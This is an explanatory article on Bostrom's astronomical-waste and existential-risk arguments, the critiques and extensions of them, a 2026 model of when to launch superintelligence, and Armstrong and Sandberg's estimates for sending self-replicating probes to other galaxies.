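# Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg on the value of settling the universe

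## Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters more than speed

Moral philosophers and researchers who study humanity's long-term future ask how much good humanity would forgo if it never spread beyond Earth, and what that implies for choices people make today. Three papers did much to shape this subject. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how much value is lost with each year of delay in settling space, and whether humanity should therefore hurry. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he asked how much weight preventing human extinction deserves relative to other goals. In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg asked whether an advanced civilisation could reach other galaxies, and what resources that would take. Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg all worked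 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in 2024.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that delaying settlement would mean losing an enormous number of potential lives, but that hurrying would still be a mistake. His argument treats settlement as something humanity would lose if it went extinct first. Whether settlement might also make humanity less likely to go extinct is a separate question.

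### What counts as an existential risk

The argument relies on the concept of existential risk, which Bostrom had defined a year earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). That paper sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

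Extinction is therefore only one of the four kinds of disaster Bostrom described. He called a sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a slow, irreversible drift away from everything people value. Whether a disaster fits the definition depends mostly on whether it is permanent. A Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it wouldn't qualify because humanity could recover from it.

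Bostrom judges existential risks by subjective probability. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide based on what they knew at the time.

### What a second of delay costs

Almost all the energy that stars give off goes unused. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could use it to support people, so potential lives are lost until one does. Bostrom calls this loss astronomical waste and estimates it for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

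The main estimate assumes that a computer could run a human mind, and that such a mind's life would count as much as anyone else's. It also assumes that the supercluster has 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations per second, so computers around all of them could perform 10^55. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs about 10^17 or fewer, and simulating surroundings good enough for ordinary experience adds little. The computers could therefore run 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, or 10^29 in round numbers.

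Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's other estimate, which counts only biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 potential lives, more than a thousand times Earth's present population.

A much bigger number was available. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had reasoned from the rate at which entropy increases that the supercluster loses at least 10^46 potential lives per century. Bostrom set this aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost order to productive use, and no known technology comes anywhere near that. An estimate offered as a lower bound should not lean on so generous an assumption. (The figure of 10^38 may not strike everyone as cautious either, but it does at least use only machines that engineers had already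 outlined.)

### Why the numbers do not favour haste

Bostrom presents, but then rejects, the argument for speed that these figures seem to support. According to that argument, if one second is worth 10^29 lives, then a tiny improvement in economic productivity that brings settlement forward by a second would do more good than almost any charity.

A delay only shortens the settled future, whereas an existential catastrophe removes it. If the settled future would last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate, a delay of d years loses d/10^9 of the total value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, in expectation. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × 10^9, which is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom says that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of *over* 10 million years.

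The same comparison can be made in lives. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, and at 10^38 lives per century, that is 10^45 lives. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 10^43 expected lives, a million times more than the 10^37 lost to a ten-year delay.

The size of the population does not affect this comparison because it appears on both sides. The break-even delay is 10 million years whether the stars support simulated minds or biological people. The enormous population figures show that a great deal is at stake, but safety matters more than speed because the settled future would last billions of years, while anyone could realistically advance or delay it only by years or decades. On these terms, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for any cut in total risk larger than one in a hundred million.

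Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. He had already proposed a similar rule of thumb, called maxipok, in 2002. He restated it in a 2013 paper, where he put the stakes as high as 10^54 years of simulated human life. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) read the 2003 paper as an argument that total utilitarianism implies maximising the chance that humanity ultimately settles space. They aimed to make the case for the long-term future from much broader premises.

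One assumption is that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this is a modest assumption, because most people regard present lives as worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably arrange at least tolerable conditions. But if those lives were worse than not existing, the argument would count them as a loss. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that the definition of a "bang" depends on the same assumption, since extinction would be no disaster if it were better not to exist.

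The argument also depends on value being aggregative, so that a happy life counts just as much when many other people are also happy. Someone who isn't a utilitarian, and who values friendship, character or beauty more than pleasure, can still accept the argument if a substantial part of what they value adds up in this way.

The argument is most vulnerable to time discounting. If someone cares 1% less about well-being for each year that it lies in the future, postponing the whole settled future by one year loses 1% of its present value. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies about one year of delay instead of 10 million. At a rate of 0.1%, it justifies about ten years. Bostrom allows that the argument can withstand some discounting, but safety's advantage over speed shrinks very fast as the rate rises. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, so the premise that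 well-being matters equally whenever it occurs is respectable, but the argument depends heavily on it.

The argument also requires the loss from waiting to be a small share of the total. Starlight goes to waste slowly, and the expansion of space carries only a minute share of galaxies out of reach each year. Finally, the percentage point in question refers to the probability that humanity settles space and survives for a long time, so averting one danger counts in full only if no later danger destroys humanity.

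### If only existing people count

The sums above count a life that is never lived as a loss. On a person-affecting view it isn't a loss, because an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but leaving the galaxies unsettled harms no one.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and found that its implications depend on how long present people might live. If none of them will live to see a settled universe, each would lose perhaps 40 years of life to sudden extinction. Across the six billion people alive at the time, that is a terrible loss, but roughly comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so existential risk becomes one very important cause among several. If medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to share in the cosmic resources, they have vastly more to gain. They then need safety, because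 a catastrophe would kill them, and also speed, because anyone who dies before the technology arrives gets nothing from it.

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies a similar trade-off for the launch of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, rather than for the settlement of space. He cites the 2003 paper as an analysis of the same tension from the impersonal side, where future people count in full. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from surgery but will die later without it.

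The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical gain, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

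A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the danger. Each year of waiting carries a 1-in-40 chance of dying first. The waits that maximise life expectancy, as given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
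| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These waits are tiny compared with the 2003 result. In the model, a person loses about 34 expected years for each year of delay: a 1-in-40 chance of losing 1,400 years, minus the year lived during the delay. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 14 expected years. So when the danger is already low, that reduction justifies a delay of about five months. In "Astronomical Waste", it justified a delay of 10 million years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

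Bostrom then finds that discounting the future at 3% a year generally lengthens the waits, as does aversion to gambling with one's life. A better quality of life after the launch shortens them, as does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have least to lose. In a further version, he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to work with. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways in which a badly run pause could backfire, and does not base any policy on the models alone.

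The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that it considers only people now alive, unlike Bostrom's earlier work, and argued that most people's preferences are very different from those in the model. People asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years would probably respond with disbelief, rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a step, and Bostrom does not discuss consent. These objections concern whether anyone should act on the model, not whether its arithmetic is right. Bostrom's reply to critics, beneath the online version of the paper, doesn't change the arithmetic either. He writes that the person-affecting stance is not "the one I would all-things-considered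 endorse", but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The 2026 paper therefore does not retract the 2003 argument, though it does show how much that argument depends on counting people who do not yet exist.

### Lasting changes and faster progress

Someone who counts future people in full can agree that the long-term future matters most and still question whether existential risk therefore matters most. The philosopher Nick Beckstead did so in a 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that what matters most is "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions of years or longer. A catastrophe would be the most dramatic change to that trajectory, but values, institutions or conventions that take hold early could also persist and leave the whole future somewhat better or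 worse. Beckstead accepts Bostrom's premise about the size of the future but doesn't assume that preventing catastrophe is the best way to influence it.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers part of this, since it includes shrieks and whimpers, which are permanent failures that fall short of extinction. How much it leaves out depends on how surviving civilisations turn out. Existential risk captures most of what is at stake if nearly all of them end up either close to the best possible future or close to worthless. But if they are spread across a wide range in between, modest but permanent improvements could matter as much as survival.

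In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, has since given both questions a common mathematical form. He plots the value humanity produces at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Faster progress moves the curve earlier by δt years. Humanity then skips δt years at today's level of value, v₀, and, if the end date stays the same, gains δt years at the final level, v₁. The benefit is about (v₁ − v₀) × δt, which does not depend on the length of the future.

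Reducing existential risk scales up the expected value of the entire future. If survival becomes more likely by a factor g, the benefit is (g − 1) × v × T, where v is the average level of value and T is the length of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, for example, makes g equal to 1.0125. When the average and final levels of value are similar, advancing progress by a time δt is worth more only if δt/T is greater than g − 1, which is Bostrom's comparison in general form. Ord's own example is on a much smaller scale. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical species, reaching every later stage one year early is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival. The improvement in survival looks far easier to achieve, since advancing progress by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive.

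Lasting improvements of the kind Beckstead describes are worth more in this framework. A change that makes every future moment 1% more valuable is worth exactly as much as a 1% increase in the chance of survival. But this holds only if the change would never have come about otherwise. Most good ideas would have occurred to someone else eventually, whereas an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

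Ord questions the 2003 paper's assumption that settling space sooner would be better, other things equal. The assumption holds if something outside human control sets the date of humanity's end, such as the stars burning out, which is the case Bostrom had in mind. But humanity might instead cause its own end, for instance through a dangerous technology that it reaches at a certain stage of development. Faster progress would then bring the end forward too. Humanity would lose δt years at today's level and gain nothing in return, unless the faster route also avoided some of the danger.

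Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that not knowing which case is the real one undermines the general argument for speed. This doesn't change Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, such as defensive technologies and collective wisdom, which might lower existential risk.

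## Bostrom's 2013 account of what an existential catastrophe would destroy

The 2003 argument ranked safety above speed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom ranked safety above almost anything else people might do for humanity as a whole, including saving a billion lives for certain. This ranking does not depend on space settlement, because his first calculation assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth.

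Bostrom's calculation estimates what human extinction would rule out. It builds on a 1984 thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, and only the second war would rule out that future.

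### Three estimates of what is at stake

The smallest estimate covers Earth alone. If the planet can support a billion people for a billion years, that amounts to 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each.

The second estimate still counts only biological people, but they live throughout the reachable universe, the region that probes launched now could ever reach as space expands. Bostrom gives it a radius of 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. At the density he uses, this region contains about 3 × 10^21 solar masses of ordinary matter. He assumes roughly one Sun-like star for every hundred solar masses and, for every thousand such stars, one planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. That makes about 3 × 10^16 planets with 10^18 life-years each, which he rounds down to 10^34 life-years. Several of these inputs are debatable,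 as he says, but an error of a factor of a thousand would still leave an astronomical number.

The third estimate replaces biological people with minds run on computers. As in 2003, each star powers 10^42 operations per second and a mind needs 10^17, so one star supports 10^25 minds. With 3 × 10^19 stars lasting five billion years on average, the total is about 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. (Bostrom equates this with 10^71 operations, which looks like a slip. A mind performing 10^17 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^24 per year, so 10^54 life-years would take more than 10^78. The life-years themselves come out right.)

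On the Earth-only estimate of 10^16 lives, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth 10^8 expected lives. For the largest estimate, 10^52 lives, Bostrom assumes only a 1% chance that it is correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. Reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, is then worth 10^30 lives. The journal version gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

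These sums also show how much settlement adds. Suppose the alternative is to save a billion lives for certain. On the Earth-only estimate, reducing existential risk does more good if the reduction is larger than one in ten million. On the settlement estimate, even with its 1% discount, the threshold falls to one in 10^41. So the prospect of settlement changes the verdict only for reductions smaller than one in ten million. (Both sums assume that humanity gets through every later danger too.)

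### Four kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom revised his 2002 classification around technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop the technology quickly whenever it wanted to, even if it doesn't build everything it could.

*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, and settlement is part of what it loses. "Humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count. Bostrom considers a civilisation an existential success if it spreads through space, achieves much of what it could, and dies only when the universe runs out of usable energy.

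In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never matures. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off, perhaps under a global regime that blocks new technology. Bostrom counts this as a catastrophe in large part because of what settling space could provide. A mature civilisation could send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find on arrival, to gather far more matter and energy than Earth and its neighbourhood contain. A stagnant humanity would forgo nearly all of this, even if it lived comfortably for a very long time.

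*Flawed realisation* could happen even if humanity settled everything within reach. Humanity matures but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right. For example, machines that aren't conscious might replace people and build an immensely wealthy civilisation, with no one to enjoy the wealth. Or things might start well but be bound to decay, for instance because rival factions waste cosmic resources in a race to settle space.

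The last class, *subsequent ruination*, covers civilisations that mature in good condition but later lose their prospects. Bostrom thinks this unlikely, partly because a disaster on one planet could not kill a humanity spread across many. He also thinks people today can do nothing about it except set good starting conditions. Its probability still matters, because a higher probability lowers the expected value of avoiding the other three classes.

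This classification fits a little awkwardly with the Earth-only estimate. In the first calculation, humanity stands to lose 10^16 lives on Earth. Those lives are one part in 10^36 of the number possible under the third estimate, so a humanity that lived all of them but never left Earth would have suffered an existential catastrophe. The two judgements are consistent, because a long future on Earth is much better than extinction and much worse than a good settled universe. But the second judgement requires value to keep adding up across galaxies, and someone could accept the first while doubting that.

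### Why a good start matters more than an early one

Bostrom counts even a delay of several million years as "brief" because a civilisation can spread no faster than light. When it matures, it will have one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system, and it will need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually gather, so whatever it produces early on is a trivial share of the total.

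A civilisation might even do best to produce little at first. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature, so it might get more computation from its energy by saving it until the universe is older and colder.

What matters most is that humanity starts on a path where it eventually gathers most of the available resources and uses them well. For example, if a civilisation would use its resources steadily for five billion years, it would lose a thousandth of the total by delaying five million years. If it used the delay to find a way to be 0.2% more efficient forever after, it would gain more than it lost.

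Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the person-affecting view. Minds running on computers, or people whose bodies could be repaired indefinitely, could live for as long as their resources lasted, so they too should care more about the whole future than about its first few years. As in his 2003 paper, this does not apply to anyone who would die before such a long life became possible.

### Maxipok and keeping options open

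Maxipok is Bostrom's rule that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb for deciding where scarce altruistic effort should go, and he accepts that there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe.

He also distinguishes it from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, since a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. Someone following maximin would therefore have to choose whatever is best if extinction is imminent, such as throwing a party.

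People can have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. It is less clear that these views make avoiding catastrophe the top priority, or that they require anyone to settle other galaxies.

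Bostrom also argues from moral uncertainty. People today may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should leave their descendants able to find out and to act on what they learn. He therefore wants humanity to reach a state with much better judgement, more ability to coordinate, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values. Even a perfectly reliable genie that granted humanity any future it wished for would be dangerous, because people might choose one that only looked good.

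Bostrom doesn't think humanity should stay as it is. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. To be safe, the rocket has to burn fuel faster and get into space. In this argument, settlement is useful because it gives humanity more resources, but nobody has to decide now what those resources are for.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

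A reduction in risk of 10^-20 is far too small for anyone to detect, yet by Bostrom's arithmetic it is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. That might be a reason to distrust the arithmetic. In an earlier story by Bostrom, a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet still maximises expected utility. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) has a new mugger make a better case, based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom acknowledges in a note in the 2013 paper that extremely small chances and infinite values raise important unresolved issues, which he leaves open.

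Refusing such bets also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

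Any theory must therefore do at least one of three things. It can be reckless, ranking an arbitrarily long shot above a sure thing. It can be timid, sometimes ranking a slightly riskier bet below a slightly safer one however much larger the riskier bet's payoff. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

For someone who maximises expected value, being timid means putting an upper limit on value. The best action today can then depend on events in remote regions of space and time, because they affect how close the world already is to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories have a problem too, because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

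How much this weakens the case for preventing extinction depends on the actual probabilities. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If they are even roughly right, a large joint effort might reduce the risk by much more than one in ten million, even though each donor's share of the reduction would be tiny, like a single voter's influence on an election. The Earth-only estimate would then be enough to support the case.

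In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to reject mainstream work on the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, but thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. The objection therefore applies most strongly to very small reductions in risk, and Bostrom's argument depends on settling the universe only for those reductions.

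### Whether a settled future would be good

If the lives in a settled universe were bad on balance, a larger one would be worse. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider a future in which humanity spreads through space much as it is now, along with farmed and wild animals. They judge human lives to be positive on average, farmed animals' lives probably negative, and wild animals' lives very unclear but potentially negative. The total in their model is positive if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if each is weighted by the square root of that number, which gives small animals relatively more weight.

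A more general argument persuades them that the future is positive in expectation. People or other agents able to settle space could probably also shape it as they liked. These agents would be likely to value things that people today value or are neutral about, and very unlikely to value exactly what people today consider bad.

The difficulty here is indifference, because much harm happens without anyone wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves point out that factory farming exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

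They add that if humanity went extinct, aliens, a species that evolved later on Earth, or an uncontrolled AI might settle the universe instead, possibly with worse results. Work to prevent extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and to encourage cooperation. They conclude that such work ranges from neutral to extremely positive on most views that judge actions by their consequences. The case is weaker for those who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

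Brauner and Grosse-Holz are also less hopeful than Bostrom about keeping options open. They think most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today.

Maxipok partly answers this objection. A settled universe full of suffering would be a flawed realisation, so anyone following the rule should try to prevent that as well as extinction. But both count as existential catastrophes under the rule, although galaxies full of suffering would be vastly worse than empty ones. Bostrom does allow that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, but maxipok provides no way to tell which is worse.

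### Outcomes between catastrophe and success

The rule also treats every outcome that avoids catastrophe as equally OK. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) argued for other lasting improvements. Bostrom conceded in an e-mailed reply that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. But he wrote that extinction is fairly all-or-nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time.

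MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give the name Dichotomy to the assumption that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever anyone does. To show what maxipok can miss without it, they divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ has a benefit of

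(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from lower existential risk, and the second is the gain from a better future if humanity survives. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. If bioterrorism is the only danger and K₀ is 1, the benefit is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, but someone following maxipok would still choose the world government.

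Futures might still cluster at the extremes if surviving civilisations converged on the best values. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator, for example, could learn what was good and not care. Futures might also cluster if goodness had an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach, but badness seems to have no such limit. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a one-in-10^22 chance that someone would devote them all to producing suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. Capping the value of good futures therefore might not solve the problem of tiny probabilities.

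A third possibility is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that the others hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might divide up space. If one group used a tenth of it in the best way and the others produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about a tenth of the maximum.

Such a division could last indefinitely, since the distances between stars might let whoever holds a star system fend off a far stronger attacker. A slightly better division would then be a permanent improvement, even if it prevented no catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there as one way to avoid dividing those resources too early.

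In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. A weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough to support it. Perhaps *most* arrangements that lock humanity out of the best futures leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had, and so already count as existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a universe split evenly between good and bad users would be an exception, but notes that MacAskill and Assadi have not shown that people who pursued their alternatives would do more good than people who followed maxipok.

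That defence fits Bostrom's description of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it does not work in the world-government case, where a modest permanent loss outweighs a real gain in safety. In that case, people would need what Bostrom, in his reply to Beckstead, called "a more complicated calculation".

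## Armstrong and Sandberg's case that the universe can be reached

In his larger estimates, Bostrom assumes that a civilisation could reach other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that it could, and with little effort. Their main subject was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life has had plenty of time and places to develop and spread, yet nobody has seen any sign of it beyond Earth. People usually discuss the paradox only for the Milky Way. If travel between galaxies is also easy, civilisations from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes their absence much harder to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a human settlement project to illustrate what aliens could have done, not as a forecast.

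### Copying nature and automating everything

Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. They therefore treat self-copying machines and artificial intelligence as achievable within a few thousand years, since bacteria already copy themselves and brains already think. Automation then makes the size of a job almost irrelevant, because machines can build more machines until there are enough to do it.

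These assumptions give more support to a probe that can copy itself than to one that can lie dormant for billions of years. An acorn uses sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so small self-copying objects are clearly possible. But no known organism has lain dormant in space for billions of years and then become active. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a probe inert enough to travel between stars could stay inert on the way to another galaxy. That may be right, but the longest trips would last millions of times longer than trips between stars.

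### From Mercury to the other galaxies

A von Neumann probe must deliver its payload, a replicator that can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Natural replicators can be lighter, since the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and a bacterium weighs far less. Their upper bound is 500 tons, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that used conservative technology and needed 500 years to copy itself. Data adds almost no weight. A gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as bits, could hold roughly all the world's data plus the brain connections of everyone in Britain. The computer-run minds in Bostrom's largest estimates could therefore travel as data.

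A launcher at home can speed the probe up, but the probe must carry its own means of slowing down. With a rocket, the mass at launch is

30 grams × exp(artanh(v/c) / u)

where v/c is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed and u is the effective exhaust speed on the same scale. For fission, u is about 0.04, for fusion 0.084 and for antimatter 0.57. Because u sits inside an exponential, a fission probe that must stop from 50% of light speed weighs 31 tonnes, while one that must stop from 80% weighs 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each engine a speed it can manage:

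| Engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

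The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy. The machines use a tenth of that energy to launch rock and metal into space. Half of this material is suitable for collectors, and processing takes five years. In five years, each square kilometre of panels can launch enough material for several hundred more, so the swarm grows exponentially. Mercury is used up after about 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. Half of its mass would be enough to surround the Sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

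Magnetic accelerators or lasers then send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. In earlier models, settlement spread outward in short hops, but a probe needs no fuel while coasting, so reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and launches probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star.

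The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion probes. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.5 billion probes. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed has 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, so the fleet needs 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the launchers use half of that, or 6.3 × 10^25 watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

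This figure covers only the launch energy. Lifting Mercury's material against its own gravity would take at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules, more than the launches. The journeys take billions of years. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that even at light speed, reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, and reaching 90% would take 60 billion.

With 500-ton replicators, each fusion probe would weigh about 250 million tonnes. The launches would still take only 11,400 years, so the result does not depend on anyone building a 30-gram replicator.

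### Rockets, dust and collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. They assume that fission engines release 90% of the energy theoretically available, whereas current reactor designs could release a little over 50%. At 50%, the rocket equation gives a fission probe a mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31, but launching the whole fleet would still take only about two days.

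Fuel storage looks like a more serious problem. The fusion design burns tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years, and the fission design burns uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. Neither would last through a journey of several billion years. The probes would need to carry longer-lived materials, such as lithium or thorium, and extra equipment to turn them into fuel near the end of the trip.

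Dust matters because a probe at 99% of light speed would hit a grain of 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms with the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. Armstrong and Sandberg take this as the most a probe could survive. The number of launches needed for one arrival is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, the exponent is about 3.4 and R is about 31, which they round up to 40. If dangerous dust were ten times denser, the exponent would be 34 and R roughly 7 × 10^14. Sending that many antimatter probes to every galaxy would take about five billion years of the swarm's output, which is about as long as the Sun has left.

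Armstrong and Sandberg write that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. But by their own formula, 31 launches through ten times the dust would still get one probe a tenth as far, or 1.3 billion light-years. The Local Group is only a few million light-years across. Slower probes can also survive heavier grains, which are rarer. At 80% of light speed the number of launches per galaxy would rise to about 20, and at 50% it would stay below two. Armstrong and Sandberg also think their dust estimate is probably too high already.

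The assumed cross-section is harder to accept. It is one square centimetre for every coasting probe, so a 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be 150 kilometres long. A probe with a one-square-metre front would have an exponent 10,000 times larger, and no number of launches would be enough unless the probe could survive bigger impacts.

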